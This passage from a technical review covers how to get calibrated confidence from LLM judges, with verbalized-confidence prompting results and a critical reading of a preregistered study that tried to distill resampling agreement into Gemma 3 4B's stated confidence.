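Verbalized confidence is the cheapest alternative when token probabilities are unavailable. *MADRAG* (2026), an essay-scoring system, switches to it for GPT-5. Hsiao improved verbalized confidence with a prompt that warned the judge it had been overconfident in the past and told it to argue both sides before answering. On 2,700 checks of factual accuracy, this lowered calibration error for all ten models tested, for example from 0.091 to 0.033 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.127 to 0.091 for GPT-5.4. The warning produced almost all of the improvement and adds only a little input, while arguing both sides adds output tokens.

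Hsiao also found that on the newer GPT models, verbalized confidence performed better than G-Eval's probability-weighted scores on tasks where human raters disagree. That comparison covers only four GPT models, and the two methods used different prompts. The newer models also gave probabilities for only five tokens, which may have disadvantaged G-Eval.

### Training one pass to predict agreement

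An operator with many items to judge could run the resampling once and then train a model to predict the result in a single pass. ProbGuard did this for the rate of harmful continuations. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state a resampling result as its confidence. Cacioli preregistered the study, filing the plan and success criteria in advance.

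Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set a target confidence from 5% to 95%, depending on how many of the ten were correct. As planned, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was correct. Nearly all of these had high targets, so the model trained on them learned to report high confidence on everything. On 1,000 new questions, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%.

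Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the plan:

| Signal on the new questions | Runs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 1 | 0.554 |
| Stated confidence, planned training | 1 | 0.509 |
| Stated confidence, trained on all questions | 1 | 0.774 |
| Entropy of the first token's probabilities | 1 | 0.701 |
| Probe on the last layer's activations | 1 | 0.805 |
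| Number of correct answers among ten samples | 10 | 0.999 |

Cacioli calls the last signal self-consistency, but it is the number of samples that match the answer key, used to predict whether the model's own answer is right. If all ten samples give the same wrong answer, this number is 0, while resampling agreement is 1. No operator could compute it for a question without a known answer, so the 0.999 is not evidence that resampling agreement predicts correctness almost perfectly.

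The training targets used the answer key in the same way, so the improvement to 0.774 doesn't show that one pass can reproduce agreement. The model learned to predict correctness, though only roughly. Almost all its confidence figures were either 5%, where it was right 22% of the time, or 95%, where it was right 77% of the time. Accuracy again fell, to 49.7%. A control trained on shuffled targets had an AUROC of 0.501, so the improvement depended on correct targets.

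A direct test would be to train a model to predict the share of samples that give the most common answer, without using the answer key, and compare its predictions with measured agreement on new questions. Sampling 2,000 items ten times takes 20,000 runs. If one pass then replaced ten, each judgment would save nine runs, and the savings would offset the sampling after about 2,200 judgments, not counting the compute for training. But even perfect predictions of agreement would assign high confidence to unanimous errors. An operator who already has labels for those 2,000 items may do better to train on correctness, which can lower the model's confidence in some of these errors.
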